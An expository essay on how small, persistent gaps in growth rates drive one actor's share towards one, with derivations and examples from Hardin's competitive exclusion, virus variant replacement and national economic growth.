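# The mathematics of differential growth rates and vanishing relative shares

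## How a small gap in growth rates becomes a large gap in shares

A quantity compounds when each year's growth is proportional to its current size. If one of two compounding quantities always grows at a slightly higher rate, its share of their total approaches 100%, and the other's share approaches zero even if that quantity keeps growing. Biologists use this result to explain how one variety of an organism replaces another, economists use it to study wealth and competing firms, and epidemiologists use it to forecast which variant of a virus will dominate. The mathematics is short, but it takes longer to work out how many years the process needs and what must stay constant during that time.

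The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, illustrated the result with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank seizes one million, taken in proportion to each depositor's holdings. At these rates, a seizure happens about every 35 years. Hardin argued that the depositor earning 2.01 percent would eventually have all the money, and that the same would hold for any difference in interest rates, however small.

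Each seizure halves both accounts, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Between seizures the ratio grows by about 0.01% a year, and nothing ever reverses that growth.

Hardin admitted that this was very strange economics. He meant it as a picture of competition in nature, with the two-million limit standing for a habitat's finite food and shelter and the interest rates for how efficiently two species produce offspring. The principle in his title is "Complete competitors cannot coexist." In what he called its weak form, the principle is conditional. If two species that do not interbreed live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, and one multiplies even the least bit faster, it will displace the other completely. In practice, ecologists use a stronger form, which drops the condition about growth rates. Hardin justified dropping it with an "axiom of inequality", according to which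 no two things or processes in the real world are precisely equal. The axiom is trivial for postage stamps, since one stamp is as good as another, but he thought it never trivial for rates of multiplication, because compounding keeps enlarging the consequences of a difference for as long as the difference lasts. On his account, even a competitive difference too small to measure directly would end in extinction.

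The axiom supports less than Hardin claimed. It implies that two growth rates are very unlikely to be equal at a given moment, but his conclusion also requires the same competitor to stay ahead from one century to the next, and the axiom gives no reason to think that this happens. Other ecologists objected to the principle on different grounds. According to Armstrong and McGehee (1980), Lawrence Slobodkin considered it a tautology, useful only as a rule of procedure for examining cases in which species coexist. Hardin had partly conceded this, writing that facts can neither prove nor disprove the principle. He compared it to Newton's first law, which nobody can test by itself because no body in the universe is free of outside forces. The objection does not undermine the result about shares, because that result is a theorem. The open question in any real case is whether its premises hold.

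Hardin saw the same logic in other fields. Versions of a gene compete for one position on a chromosome just as species compete for a niche. Firms that fear losing in unrestrained competition form cartels or make their products slightly different, and legislatures pass laws against monopoly to prevent one firm from winning outright. Frank Ramsey had proposed a related idea before Hardin's paper, conjecturing in 1928 that the most patient households would end up with all the wealth.

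### Two actors

An actor is anything whose size compounds, such as a bank account, a species or an economy. An actor's growth rate, g, is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of its size. For small rates this is close to the ordinary yearly percentage. For example, an account that earns 2 percent compound interest a year has a growth rate of ln 1.02, or about 1.98 percent a year. The rate gap, Δ, is the faster actor's growth rate minus the slower actor's. It is given in percentage points a year, and one point is entered in formulas as 0.01. An actor's share, s, is its size divided by the total size of all actors. With two actors, it often helps to use the odds, R, which are the faster actor's size divided by the slower actor's, and the log odds, ln R. When the two actors are equal in size, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. When the faster actor has 99 percent of the total, the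 odds are 99 and the log odds are about 4.6.

Let X₁ be the size of the faster actor and X₂ the size of the slower one. With constant growth rates g₁ and g₂,

X₁(t) = X₁(0)·exp(g₁t) and X₂(t) = X₂(0)·exp(g₂t).

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds. The two exponentials combine into one, whose exponent contains only the difference between the rates:

R(t) = R₀·exp((g₁ − g₂)t) = R₀·exp(Δt),

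where R₀ stands for the odds at the start. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln R(t) = ln R₀ + Δt.

The log odds increase by the same amount, Δ, each year, whether the faster-growing actor holds a millionth of the total or nearly all of it. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing tumour cells, uses the same derivation to predict how a mixture of two cell lines will change, given the growth rate of each.

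To get from odds back to shares, note that the faster actor's share is s = R/(1 + R), so that the slower actor's share is 1 − s = 1/(1 + R). Differentiating s with respect to time, and using the fact that R grows at the rate Δ, gives

ds/dt = ΔR/(1 + R)² = Δs(1 − s).

This is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δt)/R₀).

The faster actor's share, s, rises at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), which peaks at a quarter when s is one half. With a gap of one percentage point in growth rates, the faster actor gains a quarter of a percentage point of share a year when its share is one half, but only about a hundredth of a point when its share is 1 percent. Shares therefore barely move for a long time, then reverse fairly quickly, then barely move again, even though the gap in growth rates is constant and the log odds of the share rise in a straight line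 throughout.

These formulas depend only on the gap between the growth rates. Suppose two actors start equal and grow at 1 and 2 percent a year, while another two start equal and grow at 10 and 11 percent. After a century, the faster actor has grown by a factor of about 7 in the first pair and about 60,000 in the second, but in both cases it holds 73 percent of the pair's total. The formulas also apply when both actors shrink. If one shrinks at 3 percent a year and the other at 2 percent, the second gains share.

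Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised experimental biologists for using the ratio of two growth rates to measure the strength of selection. By that measure the pair at 1 and 2 percent would look far more unequal than the pair at 10 and 11 percent, yet shares shift at the same speed in both. Of the nine studies Chevin surveyed, six reported only ratios, from which a reader cannot work out how fast one type replaces the other. Saying that one economy is growing "twice as fast" as another has the same problem. The phrase describes economies growing at 0.2 and 0.1 percent as well as economies growing at 10 and 5 percent, but shares shift fifty times as fast in the second pair.

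### How long it takes

Log odds rise by Δ a year, so the years needed for any change in shares equal the change in log odds divided by Δ. Going from 50 to 99 percent raises the log odds from 0 to 4.6, which takes 4.6/Δ years. Going from 1 to 99 percent starts at −4.6, so it takes twice as long, 9.2/Δ years.

| Rate gap (points a year) | Years for the odds to double | Years from 50 to 90 percent | Years from 50 to 99 percent | Years from 1 to 99 percent |
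|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0098 (Hardin's bank) | 7,070 | 22,400 | 46,900 | 93,700 |
| 0.1 | 693 | 2,197 | 4,595 | 9,190 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 439 | 919 | 1,838 |
| 1 | 69 | 220 | 460 | 919 |
| 2 | 35 | 110 | 230 | 460 |
| 5 | 14 | 44 | 92 | 184 |
| 10 | 7 | 22 | 46 | 92 |

Hardin's richer depositor needs about 47,000 years to go from half of the money to 99 percent, and in that time the bank would carry out more than 1,300 seizures. After 5,000 years, roughly the span of written history, the depositor would have 62 percent. The gap is slightly under a hundredth of a point because the growth rates are the logarithms of 1.0201 and 1.02, not the interest rates themselves. At the other end of the table, an actor with a growth advantage of ten points a year goes from half to 99 percent within a human lifetime.

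The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out the same times for organisms long before, in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection* (1924). He considered two types that do not interbreed, with 999 of one surviving for every 1,000 of the other. The ratio between them changes by a constant factor each generation, and Haldane calculated that the favoured type needs 9,184 generations to rise from 1 to 99 percent of the population. The formula 9.2/Δ, with a gap of 0.1 percent per generation, gives 9,190. He also noted that when selection is weak, the time is inversely proportional to the advantage.

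The starting share matters much less than the gap in growth rates, because it affects the time needed to catch up only through a logarithm. An actor that begins with a millionth of the total has log odds of −13.8 and needs 13.8/Δ years to reach half the total, or about 1,380 years at a gap of one percentage point and 138 years at ten. Starting with 1 percent, ten thousand times as much, would cut these times to a third. Late in the process, the slower actor's share falls by a constant factor per year and takes about 2.3/Δ years to shrink to a tenth of its value. At a gap of one point, the faster actor therefore needs about 230 years to go from 99 to 99.9 percent.

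The principle of exclusion is most open to attack over these times, because a small gap leads to the same limit as a large one but may take too long to reach it for the limit to matter. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, writing a year after Hardin, accepted that the principle was analytically true but found it at first sight "of little empirical interest", since real communities rarely if ever come near the equilibrium the theory describes. He pointed out that the elementary proof leaves out time. If conditions change, the competitors' paths change too, perhaps long before either has won. Hutchinson concluded only that failure to reach the end state is no evidence that such competition is absent from nature. Hardin had geological time in mind, in which 47,000 years is brief. For a bank, a state or a family, the same figure is hardly a prediction, because no such institution has kept a constant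 advantage over a rival for anything like so long.

### Many actors and the average growth rate

With more than two actors, let Xᵢ be the size of actor i, gᵢ its growth rate and sᵢ its share. The total grows at the share-weighted average of the individual rates,

ḡ = Σ sᵢgᵢ,

because each actor contributes to the growth of the total in proportion to its size. A share is a size divided by the total, so its growth rate is the growth rate of the size minus that of the total. That gives

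dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ),

which mathematicians call the replicator equation. An actor gains share while it grows faster than the average and loses share once it grows more slowly. With two actors the equation reduces to the logistic equation above.

An actor's share can start to fall without any change in its own growth rate, because the average growth rate changes over time. Suppose three actors grow at 1, 3 and 4 percent a year and start with 90, 9 and 1 percent of the total. The average is then 1.21 percent, so the actor growing at 3 percent gains share quickly, almost all of it from the actor growing at 1 percent. Its share peaks after 173 years at just under 52 percent. By then the actor growing at 4 percent has a third of the total, and its growth has raised the average to 3 percent. The middle actor's share then declines, reaching 1 percent about five centuries later. Anyone who compared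 only the two largest actors in the first hundred years would have wrongly expected the middle actor to dominate in the long run.

An actor's share at time t is its starting size multiplied by exp(gᵢt), divided by the sum of the same term for all actors. Epidemiologists fit this formula to counts of virus variants and call the method multinomial logistic regression. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* compares it with more elaborate models. The ratio between any two actors' shares changes at a rate that depends only on the gap between their growth rates. A third actor can shrink both shares, but it cannot affect their ratio while the growth rates stay fixed.

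What happens to the average itself follows from the replicator equation in two steps. With constant individual rates, the average changes only because the shares change:

dḡ/dt = Σ gᵢ(dsᵢ/dt) = Σ gᵢsᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

The sum Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ) is zero, by the definition of an average. Subtracting ḡ times that sum therefore changes nothing, and leaves

dḡ/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, with each actor weighted by its share. A variance cannot be negative, so the average growth rate never falls, and it rises as long as actors with different rates remain. It stops rising when the fastest-growing of the initial actors holds the entire total, because the variance is then zero.

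If a total consists of two equal parts growing at 2 and 5 percent a year, its average growth rate begins at 3.5 percent. Each part's rate is 1.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.015², or 0.000225, and the average at first rises by 0.0225 percentage points a year. After 50 years the faster part makes up 82 percent of the total, and the average is 4.45 percent. After 100 years the average is 4.86 percent and rising by only 0.004 percentage points a year. It never exceeds 5 percent. Someone with data on only the total would see its growth rate rise for more than a century, even though each part grew at a constant rate.

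The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a version of this result in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", with fitness, meaning reproductive success, in place of the growth rate. It set off a long dispute. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the mathematician John Baez (2021) explains that if individual growth rates depend on the sizes of the populations, the average growth rate changes both because the shares change and because the rates themselves change. The variance equals only the change due to the shares, so average growth can decline even in a highly varied population. Warren Ewens, one of the biologists who worked out this reading, concluded that the theorem lacked the biological substance Fisher had claimed for it.

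Despite the objection, Baez proves that the squared rate of change of each share, divided by that share and summed over all shares, equals the variance of the growth rates at that moment. This holds even when the rates depend on population sizes. Shares therefore change whenever growth rates differ, and the size of the differences determines how fast, whether or not the average growth rate rises.

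The variance result is exact when growth rates are measured, as here, by yearly changes in a logarithm. For growth factors per period, such as 1.02 and 1.05, the average rises over one period by the variance divided by the average, as both *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derive. For the two halves just described, the first year's rise is then 0.0217 percentage points instead of 0.0225. The difference is negligible at growth rates of a few percent but large for bacteria that multiply many times over between measurements.

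Economists have adopted both the result and its name. Metcalfe (1994) applies it to competing firms in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*. In this setting, an industry's average performance can rise without any firm improving, because the better firms expand faster than the rest.

### Why a share approaches one without reaching it

The slower actor's share is 1/(1 + R). This stays above zero however large R becomes, so the faster actor's share can get arbitrarily close to one but never reaches it. Harris, whose paper models AI systems that design their own successors, says that a group "takes over" if its share tends to one. He proves that this happens whenever the group's long-run growth factor per generation exceeds that of everyone else, even if its growth varies. If a and b lie between the two long-run factors, with a < b, then in every generation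 t after some point, the rest of the population is smaller than aᵗ and the group is larger than bᵗ. The rest therefore has a share of at most 1/(1 + (b/a)ᵗ), which shrinks towards zero.

Hardin, by contrast, wrote that one depositor ends up with all the money, but this follows only because he assumed, in parentheses, that a penny cannot be subdivided. If the accounts start equal, the poorer depositor's balance would first drop below one cent after about 188,000 years. If the bank then rounds that balance down to zero, the exclusion is complete. Without a smallest unit, the poorer depositor would always keep some fraction of a cent.

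Organisms also come in whole units, so a faster type can replace the others completely. In *Population Genetics and Evolution*, Joachim Krug (2018) derives how long this takes in a population held at N individuals. A faster type that starts as one individual and does not die out will have replaced all the others after about 2·ln(N − 1)/Δ generations, where Δ is now the gap per generation. For a population of 100, that is 9.2/Δ, the same as the time from 1 to 99 percent in the table. For a population of a million, it is 27.6/Δ, only three times as long.

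Chance also matters because populations are made of whole individuals. Some leave no offspring through bad luck, so the faster type can die out while it is rare. Under Krug's formulas, a single individual with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 1 percent chance of founding a lineage that takes over a large population. Starting from half the population is much safer, but population size still matters. With the same advantage and an even start, the faster type wins 62 percent of the time in a population of 100 and more than 99 percent of the time in a population of 1,000. Chance dominates when the gap is no larger than about 1/N, where N is the population size, so Hardin's claim that no difference is too small to matter fails in small populations. Hardin knew of Thomas Park's experiments with two species of flour beetle, which ran for more than a decade. One species always eliminated the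 other, but under certain fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Hardin thought it unclear how to interpret this.

### What the derivation assumes

Hardin's bank has several features that real competitors often lack:

- The gap in growth rates lasts, and the same actor stays ahead.
- Growth is steady, with no good and bad years.
- The growth rates are simply given, as the interest rates are, and do not depend on what each actor chooses to save or spend.
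- Any limit on total size bears on both actors in proportion to their holdings.
- Nothing passes from one actor to the other through taxes, wages, gifts, theft or migration.
- One fixed measure of size applies to both actors throughout, so that a dollar in one account is worth as much as a dollar in the other.

Plotting log odds over time shows whether the gap in growth rates is constant, because a constant gap produces a straight line and a shrinking gap makes the line bend. England's change from the Delta to the Omicron variant of the coronavirus is unusually well recorded, because a survey called REACT-1 swabbed random samples of the population and so avoided the biases of ordinary test counts. Using this survey, Eales, de Oliveira Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*, estimated that Delta infections outnumbered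 Omicron infections by about twelve to one on 7 December 2021. The two were level by 14 December, and Omicron made up 90 percent of infections by 23 December. Omicron's log odds therefore rose by 2.5 in the first seven days (0.35 a day) and by 2.2 in the next nine (0.24 a day).

The daily gap between Omicron's and Delta's growth rates continued to shrink. Eales and colleagues put it at 0.37 on 3 December and 0.11 on 8 January, with an average of 0.21 over the whole period. With a gap of 0.37, a variant goes from half of all infections to 99 percent in 12 days, but with a gap of 0.11 it needs 42. They suggest that the gap shrank because Omicron infections followed one another at shorter intervals than Delta infections did, and because Omicron may have spread first among younger, more sociable and less vaccinated people. The Alpha variant had lost part of its advantage in a similar way a year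 earlier. Omicron still displaced Delta almost entirely because its shrinking advantage lasted long enough.

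## Whether the gap in growth rates lasts

Omicron's advantage over Delta shrank by more than two thirds in five weeks, yet Omicron still took over almost completely. The faster actor therefore does not need a constant gap. When the gap changes over time, the log odds equal their starting value plus the sum of all the gaps since the start:

ln R(t) = ln R₀ + ∫₀ᵗ Δ(u) du.

The faster actor's share tends to one if and only if this running total grows without limit. If the total levels off at a finite number S, the odds level off at R₀·exp(S), and the slower actor's share levels off at a positive value. With more than two actors, the same condition has to hold between the leader and each rival.

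### How fast a gap can shrink

Suppose two actors start at equal size, and the gap between their growth rates starts at 5 percentage points a year and decays exponentially at 5 percent a year. The gap then halves about every 14 years, and its total over all future time is 0.05/0.05, or 1. The ratio of the faster actor's size to the slower's therefore rises only by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the faster actor's share levels off at about 73 percent. If the gap halved every 50 years instead, the total would be about 3.6 and the share would level off at about 97 percent.

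| Years for the gap to halve | Final share: 5-point gap, starting from 50 percent | Final share: 5-point gap, starting from 1 percent | Final share: 1-point gap, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 2% | 54% |
| 14 | 73% | 3% | 55% |
| 25 | 86% | 6% | 59% |
| 50 | 97% | 27% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% | 81% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the gap in growth rates is constant, the starting share affects only how long the faster-growing actor takes to approach 100 percent, but if the gap decays exponentially, it also affects the final share. For example, an actor that starts with 1 percent of the total and a 5-percentage-point growth advantage that halves every 50 years never gets past 27 percent.

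The faster actor's share can still tend to one when the gap shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose the gap after t years is 0.05/(1 + t/20). It too starts at 5 points and at first declines by 5 percent a year, but later it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The running total is ln(1 + t/20), which eventually exceeds any number, so the share tends to one. The odds are 1 + t/20, so they rise linearly instead of exponentially. The faster actor needs 1,960 years to reach 99 percent, compared with 92 years at a constant 5 points. A gap that shrinks like 1/t is the borderline case, because the total is finite for higher powers such as 1/t².

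Early data can hardly distinguish these cases. After ten years the faster actor has 60 percent of the total whether the gap decays exponentially or like 1/t. After twenty years it has 65 percent with exponential decay and 67 percent with 1/t decay, although the eventual shares are 73 and 100 percent. No finite record can show that the gap's sum over time is infinite. It is more useful to ask whether the gap will add up to enough within the period of interest. Going from half to 99 percent takes a cumulative gap of 4.6, or 460 point-years, which could be one point for 460 years or five points for 92.

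Omicron passes this practical test even on a pessimistic assumption. In England, its daily growth rate initially exceeded Delta's by 0.37, and this gap shrank by about 3.4 percent a day. If the gap had kept decaying exponentially at that rate, it would have added up to about 11 from 3 December 2021 onwards. On that date, Delta infections outnumbered Omicron infections by roughly fifty to one, so Omicron needed a total of about 8.5 to reach a 99 percent share. Its share would have levelled off at about 99.9 percent.

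### When growth slows with size

In these examples the gap shrinks as time passes, whatever the actors' sizes. It can also shrink because the actors grow. Returns to size describe whether an actor's growth rate falls, stays the same or rises as the actor gets bigger. A simple model is

dx/dt = k·xᵖ,

where x is the actor's size, k measures how good it is at growing, and p sets the returns to size. The growth rate is the right-hand side divided by x, or k·xᵖ⁻¹. If p is 1, the growth rate is k at every size, and the actor with the higher k takes everything. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as the actor gets bigger.

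For p below 1, the solution is

x(t)¹⁻ᵖ = x(0)¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − p)kt.

The last term grows forever, so the starting size eventually becomes negligible, and the ratio between two actors with the same p settles at (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p)). With p = 0.5, a 10 percent advantage in k gives a ratio of 1.1², or 1.21, and the actor with the advantage ends up with 55 percent of the total. With p = 0.9, the ratio is 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, and that actor's final share is 72 percent. With p = 0.99, the share exceeds 99.9 percent. Even a p slightly below 1 prevents complete takeover, but the other actor's remaining share may be tiny.

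This agrees with the condition on the total gap. Both actors' growth rates eventually come close to 1/((1 − p)t), whatever their values of k, and the gap between them shrinks like 1/t². Suppose two actors of size 1 have k = 0.055 and k = 0.05, with p = 0.5. At first they grow at 5.5 and 5 percent a year. After a century both grow at between 1.4 and 1.5 percent, and the actor with the higher k has 53 percent of the total. With p = 1 it would have 62 percent by then, and 99 percent after 919 years.

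Starting shares don't affect the outcome here, unlike when the gap decays with time. With p = 0.5, even the actor with the lower k rises from 1 percent of the total to 45 percent, because small actors grow faster than large ones.

The model comes from research on the origin of life. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argued that the first molecules to serve as templates for their own copies multiplied more slowly than exponentially. A copy and its template tend to stick together, and neither can serve as a template until they separate. As a molecule becomes more common, a larger share of it is bound in such pairs. The population would therefore have stayed varied instead of being taken over by one type. They thought this variety important because inaccurate copying kept each replicator small.

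*Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) credits the equation to Szathmáry and Maynard Smith and derives the limiting shares for any number of types. It also proves that the limits are the same if the total population is held constant. Biologists call the outcome for p below 1 "survival of everybody", in contrast to survival of the fittest at p = 1. According to Karev and Koonin, almost all artificial replicators studied in the laboratory grow with p below 1. When p is above 1, a type that starts out large enough can beat a more efficient rival, as *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* explains for molecules that produce their own catalysts.

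"Survival of everybody" depends partly on a flaw in the equation. As a type becomes rare, its growth rate k·xᵖ⁻¹ rises without limit, so nothing can die out. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) models the pairing and separation of strands directly. There, a rare type has a finite maximum growth rate, which it reaches when its strands hardly ever meet. If that maximum is below the rate at which the system removes strands, the type disappears. Many types can still coexist, but not an unlimited number. In finite populations, chance also limits coexistence. In the simulations of *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, most types coexisted stably when populations were large and replication rates differed little.

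Kovács and colleagues also examined what happens when one type never forms pairs with others of its kind and therefore grows exponentially. That type absorbs any increase in the total concentration, even if it copies itself more slowly than the types that do form pairs, and their amounts stay the same. In the simple equation, too, a difference in returns to size can outweigh a large initial difference in growth rates. If one actor grows at a steady 1 percent a year and an equally large rival with p = 0.5 starts at 5 percent, the rival's growth rate falls to 1 percent after 160 years, when it is five times as large as the steady actor. The steady actor catches up after about 530 years, and from then on its share rises towards one.

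It is unclear how often p is below 1 outside chemistry. Kovács and colleagues describe the evidence for such growth in populations of biological species as controversial.

### Virus variants: gaps that lasted long enough

The Alpha variant of the coronavirus, which spread through England in late 2020, had a nearly constant growth advantage. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) estimated from more than 150,000 virus samples sequenced across the UK that Alpha's growth rate exceeded that of the previously dominant variant by 0.104 a day (95 percent confidence interval 0.100 to 0.108). With a gap of that size, a variant goes from 1 to 99 percent of infections in 88 days. By 29 March 2021, Alpha caused roughly 95 percent of new infections in England.

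The estimates were similar across the regions of the UK. Alpha's growth rate exceeded that of other variants by 0.08 a day in Denmark, 0.10 in Switzerland and 0.08 in the United States. Davies and colleagues found that Alpha's relative growth declined only slightly over time, so its log odds rose in an almost straight line. They cautioned that the latest part of the decline was sensitive to samples that laboratories had not yet processed.

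The line stayed nearly straight even though England went into and out of lockdown, as one would expect if Alpha's advantage was that each infection caused more new ones. An epidemic's growth rate is roughly the logarithm of the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, divided by the time between successive infections. Davies and colleagues took this time to be 5.5 days, which makes Alpha's reproduction number 77 percent higher than its rival's. If a lockdown halves both reproduction numbers, both growth rates fall by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change.

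An advantage in speed can instead become a disadvantage when conditions change. Suppose two variants have the same reproduction number, but one passes from person to person every 4 days and the other every 5.5 days. If each case infects 1.5 others, the quicker variant's growth rate is 2.8 percentage points a day higher. If each case infects only 0.8 others, the quicker variant declines faster, and its growth rate is 1.5 percentage points a day lower. Davies and colleagues used a model of the epidemic to test whether a shorter time between infections explained Alpha's spread. In that model, Alpha's share should have fallen under the strict rules of late December 2020, and the fit to the data was poor. A version in which Alpha was more transmissible fitted best. Whether a gap survives a change in conditions thus depends on its cause, which may not be clear from data collected under only one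 set of conditions.

Later variants also had large advantages, but less steady ones. *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data* (Figgins and Bedford, 2026) used daily case counts and sequenced samples from 34 US states between January 2021 and March 2022. In one of its models, each variant multiplies the reproduction number by a fixed factor, and in another the factor can change. In the fixed model, Delta's factor relative to older viruses was between 1.6 and 2.0, depending on the state, and Omicron's was between 2.0 and 4.4. The flexible model gave broadly similar estimates, but Delta's advantage rose and fell between June and January.

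In the flexible model, Omicron's advantage also appears to have drifted upwards after December, while in England the gap between its growth rate and Delta's was shrinking. These findings need not conflict, because the first concerns a ratio of reproduction numbers and the second a difference in growth rates. Converting between the two measures requires an assumption about the time between infections, and Figgins and Bedford warn that a wrong assumption biases the estimated advantage.

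Forecasters who assume a constant gap usually do so for a limited period. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* describes Duotang, a tool for tracking variants in Canada. It fits a straight line to a variant's log odds, relative to whichever variant predominated early in the window, over a period of, for example, four months. Four months is long enough for a virus, since a variant with Alpha's advantage needs less than three months to go from 1 to 99 percent.

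### New entrants

Alpha's dominance was brief, although its advantage over the older variants never disappeared. In the United States, Delta was spreading rapidly by May 2021 and largely replaced Alpha and other circulating variants that summer. Omicron then displaced Delta within months of emerging in late 2021. The derivation for constant growth rates assumes a fixed set of actors. A faster newcomer changes who wins but does not prevent concentration, because it gains share by the same process as the previous leader did.

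An entrant must grow faster than the current leader to displace it. The Mu variant had an advantage of 1.2 to 1.8 over older viruses, enough to have replaced them, but Figgins and Bedford found that it did not outcompete Delta in any of the 34 states. In the model of Kovács and colleagues, at most one exponentially growing type can persist at equilibrium, and any faster exponential type that enters replaces it.

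The more often faster-growing types arrive, the less concentrated the total usually is. Suppose an entrant starts with one ten-thousandth of the total, and its growth rate is 0.1 a day higher than that of a leader with nearly all the rest. It takes about 92 days to draw level. One type therefore holds nearly everything most of the time if faster entrants arrive once every few years, but if they arrive every few weeks, several types share the total at any moment, and each may lose its lead before its share gets near 100 percent. SARS-CoV-2 variants replaced one another quickly in early 2025. *Global Emergence and Spread of the XFG SARS-CoV-2 Variant* reports that XEC was the most common variant worldwide in January, LP.8.1 had overtaken it by mid-March, and LP.8.1 was declining from mid-April as NB.1.8.1 rose.

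Whether a lead has ended can also depend on how one groups the actors. Omicron descendants such as BA.2 and BA.5 outgrew the earlier BA.1. BA.1 lost its lead if each descendant counts as a separate actor, but if Omicron counts as a single actor, its lead continued and its growth rate rose as its faster descendants spread. The same choice arises for a firm that buys a faster-growing rival or a family whose wealth passes to its heirs.

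### National economies: gaps that faded

Differences between national growth rates can be large, but they seldom last. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), Easterly, Kremer and colleagues compared countries' growth in output per worker or per person across successive periods. The correlation from one decade to the next was between 0.1 and 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that countries' growth rates kept the same relative spacing, and 0 would mean that past growth had no linear relation to later growth. When they ranked 115 countries by growth in 1960–73 and again in 1974–88, the correlation between the rankings was 0.21. Removing Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan halved that correlation.

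Errors in the data could make the correlation between decades look too low, since an overestimate of output in 1970 would raise measured growth in the 1960s and lower it in the 1970s. Easterly and colleagues tested for this by leaving a gap of one or more years between the periods, and the correlation stayed the same or fell. In a smaller set of 23 countries, the correlation between successive 30-year periods from 1870 to 1988 was also low, at about 0.1.

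In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) repeated the exercise with data on output per person up to 2010 for as many as 142 countries.

| Periods compared | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|
| Adjacent decades | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Decades with one decade between them | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Decades with two decades between them | −0.02 and 0.15 |
| Adjacent 20-year periods | 0.26 to 0.46 |
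| 20-year periods with two decades between them | 0.05 |

The stronger evidence that gaps in growth rates fade is that the correlation between a country's growth in one period and in another falls as the periods move apart. A low correlation between adjacent decades is not enough by itself, because it could also occur with permanent gaps. If each country had its own permanent growth rate, plus a large random amount each decade, the correlation might be only 0.3. But it would be 0.3 between any two decades, however far apart, and the permanent gaps would eventually determine the shares.

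Pritchett and Summers estimate that the best prediction is for about 30 percent of a country's current lead or lag in growth to persist into the next decade. If two economies start at equal size, one grows 5 points a year faster for a decade, and each later decade retains 30 percent of the previous decade's gap, the gap adds up to 71 point-years in total. The faster economy approaches roughly twice the size of the slower one, and its share of their combined output levels off at 67 percent. This calculation leaves out differences in population growth, which also affect total output.

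Small permanent gaps are consistent with the data. With 142 countries, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so a true correlation of 0.05 between distant decades would be hard to detect. The standard deviation of growth rates across countries is about 2 points, so if permanent differences accounted for 5 percent of the variance, their standard deviation would be about 0.45 points. A gap of that size would take roughly a thousand years to move an economy from half of a two-country total to 99 percent, so it would matter little on the timescale of existing states.

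Easterly and colleagues found that countries' characteristics, such as education levels, were much more stable than their growth rates, with the characteristics showing correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from one decade to the next. They offered two interpretations. One is that a country's characteristics determine its long-run growth, but temporary shocks also have a large effect. For instance, changes in the prices of a country's exports and imports explained much of the variation in growth over a decade. The other is that worldwide technological change sets every country's long-run growth rate, while a country's own characteristics determine how rich it is relative to others.

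On the second interpretation, any improvement produces a finite total gap. A reform that eventually doubles a country's relative income adds ln 2, or 69 point-years, to its log odds. This could come from about seven extra points of growth for ten years or one extra point for 69, after which the country grows at the same rate as the others. The stability of relative incomes fits this view. Growth rates varied widely between 1960 and 1988, yet income per person in 1960 had a correlation of 0.92 with income per person in 1988.

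Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China's growth continued at its then-current rate, its output would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. They thought this very unlikely because growth that fast rarely lasts, though they did not consider a sharp slowdown inevitable. China has since slowed, but its growth has not fallen to the average. According to *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?*, the average country grew by 2 percent in 2024, and China was among the one in ten that grew by more than 4.7 percent. *Neoclassical China* compares China with earlier growth miracles, including Japan. In each of them, productivity growth relative to the United States declined steadily after the fastest phase. The paper's model projects that China's output per person will be about 38 percent of the US level around 2100.

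A gap in growth rates can also reverse. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) reports that income per person in the United States was 17 times that of India in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990. Over that period, US income per person grew an average of 1.4 percentage points a year faster than India's. Had that gap continued, the ratio would have reached about 44 by 2017. Instead it fell to 9, which implies that India's income per person grew about 4.5 points a year faster on average after 1990. The gap between rich and poor countries in general also reversed. Rich countries grew faster on average in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, by between 1.1 and 1.8 points a year. Poor countries grew faster by 1.5 points a year in the 2000s and 0.65 points in the 2010s, perhaps partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

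Patel and colleagues also updated the evidence on persistence by correlating growth in one year with growth in the next. They confirmed that persistence is generally low, but found that it has become highest in middle-income countries. A faster growth rate among those countries is therefore a somewhat better guide to future growth than it once was, although a correlation between adjacent years is of little use for predicting the next half-century.

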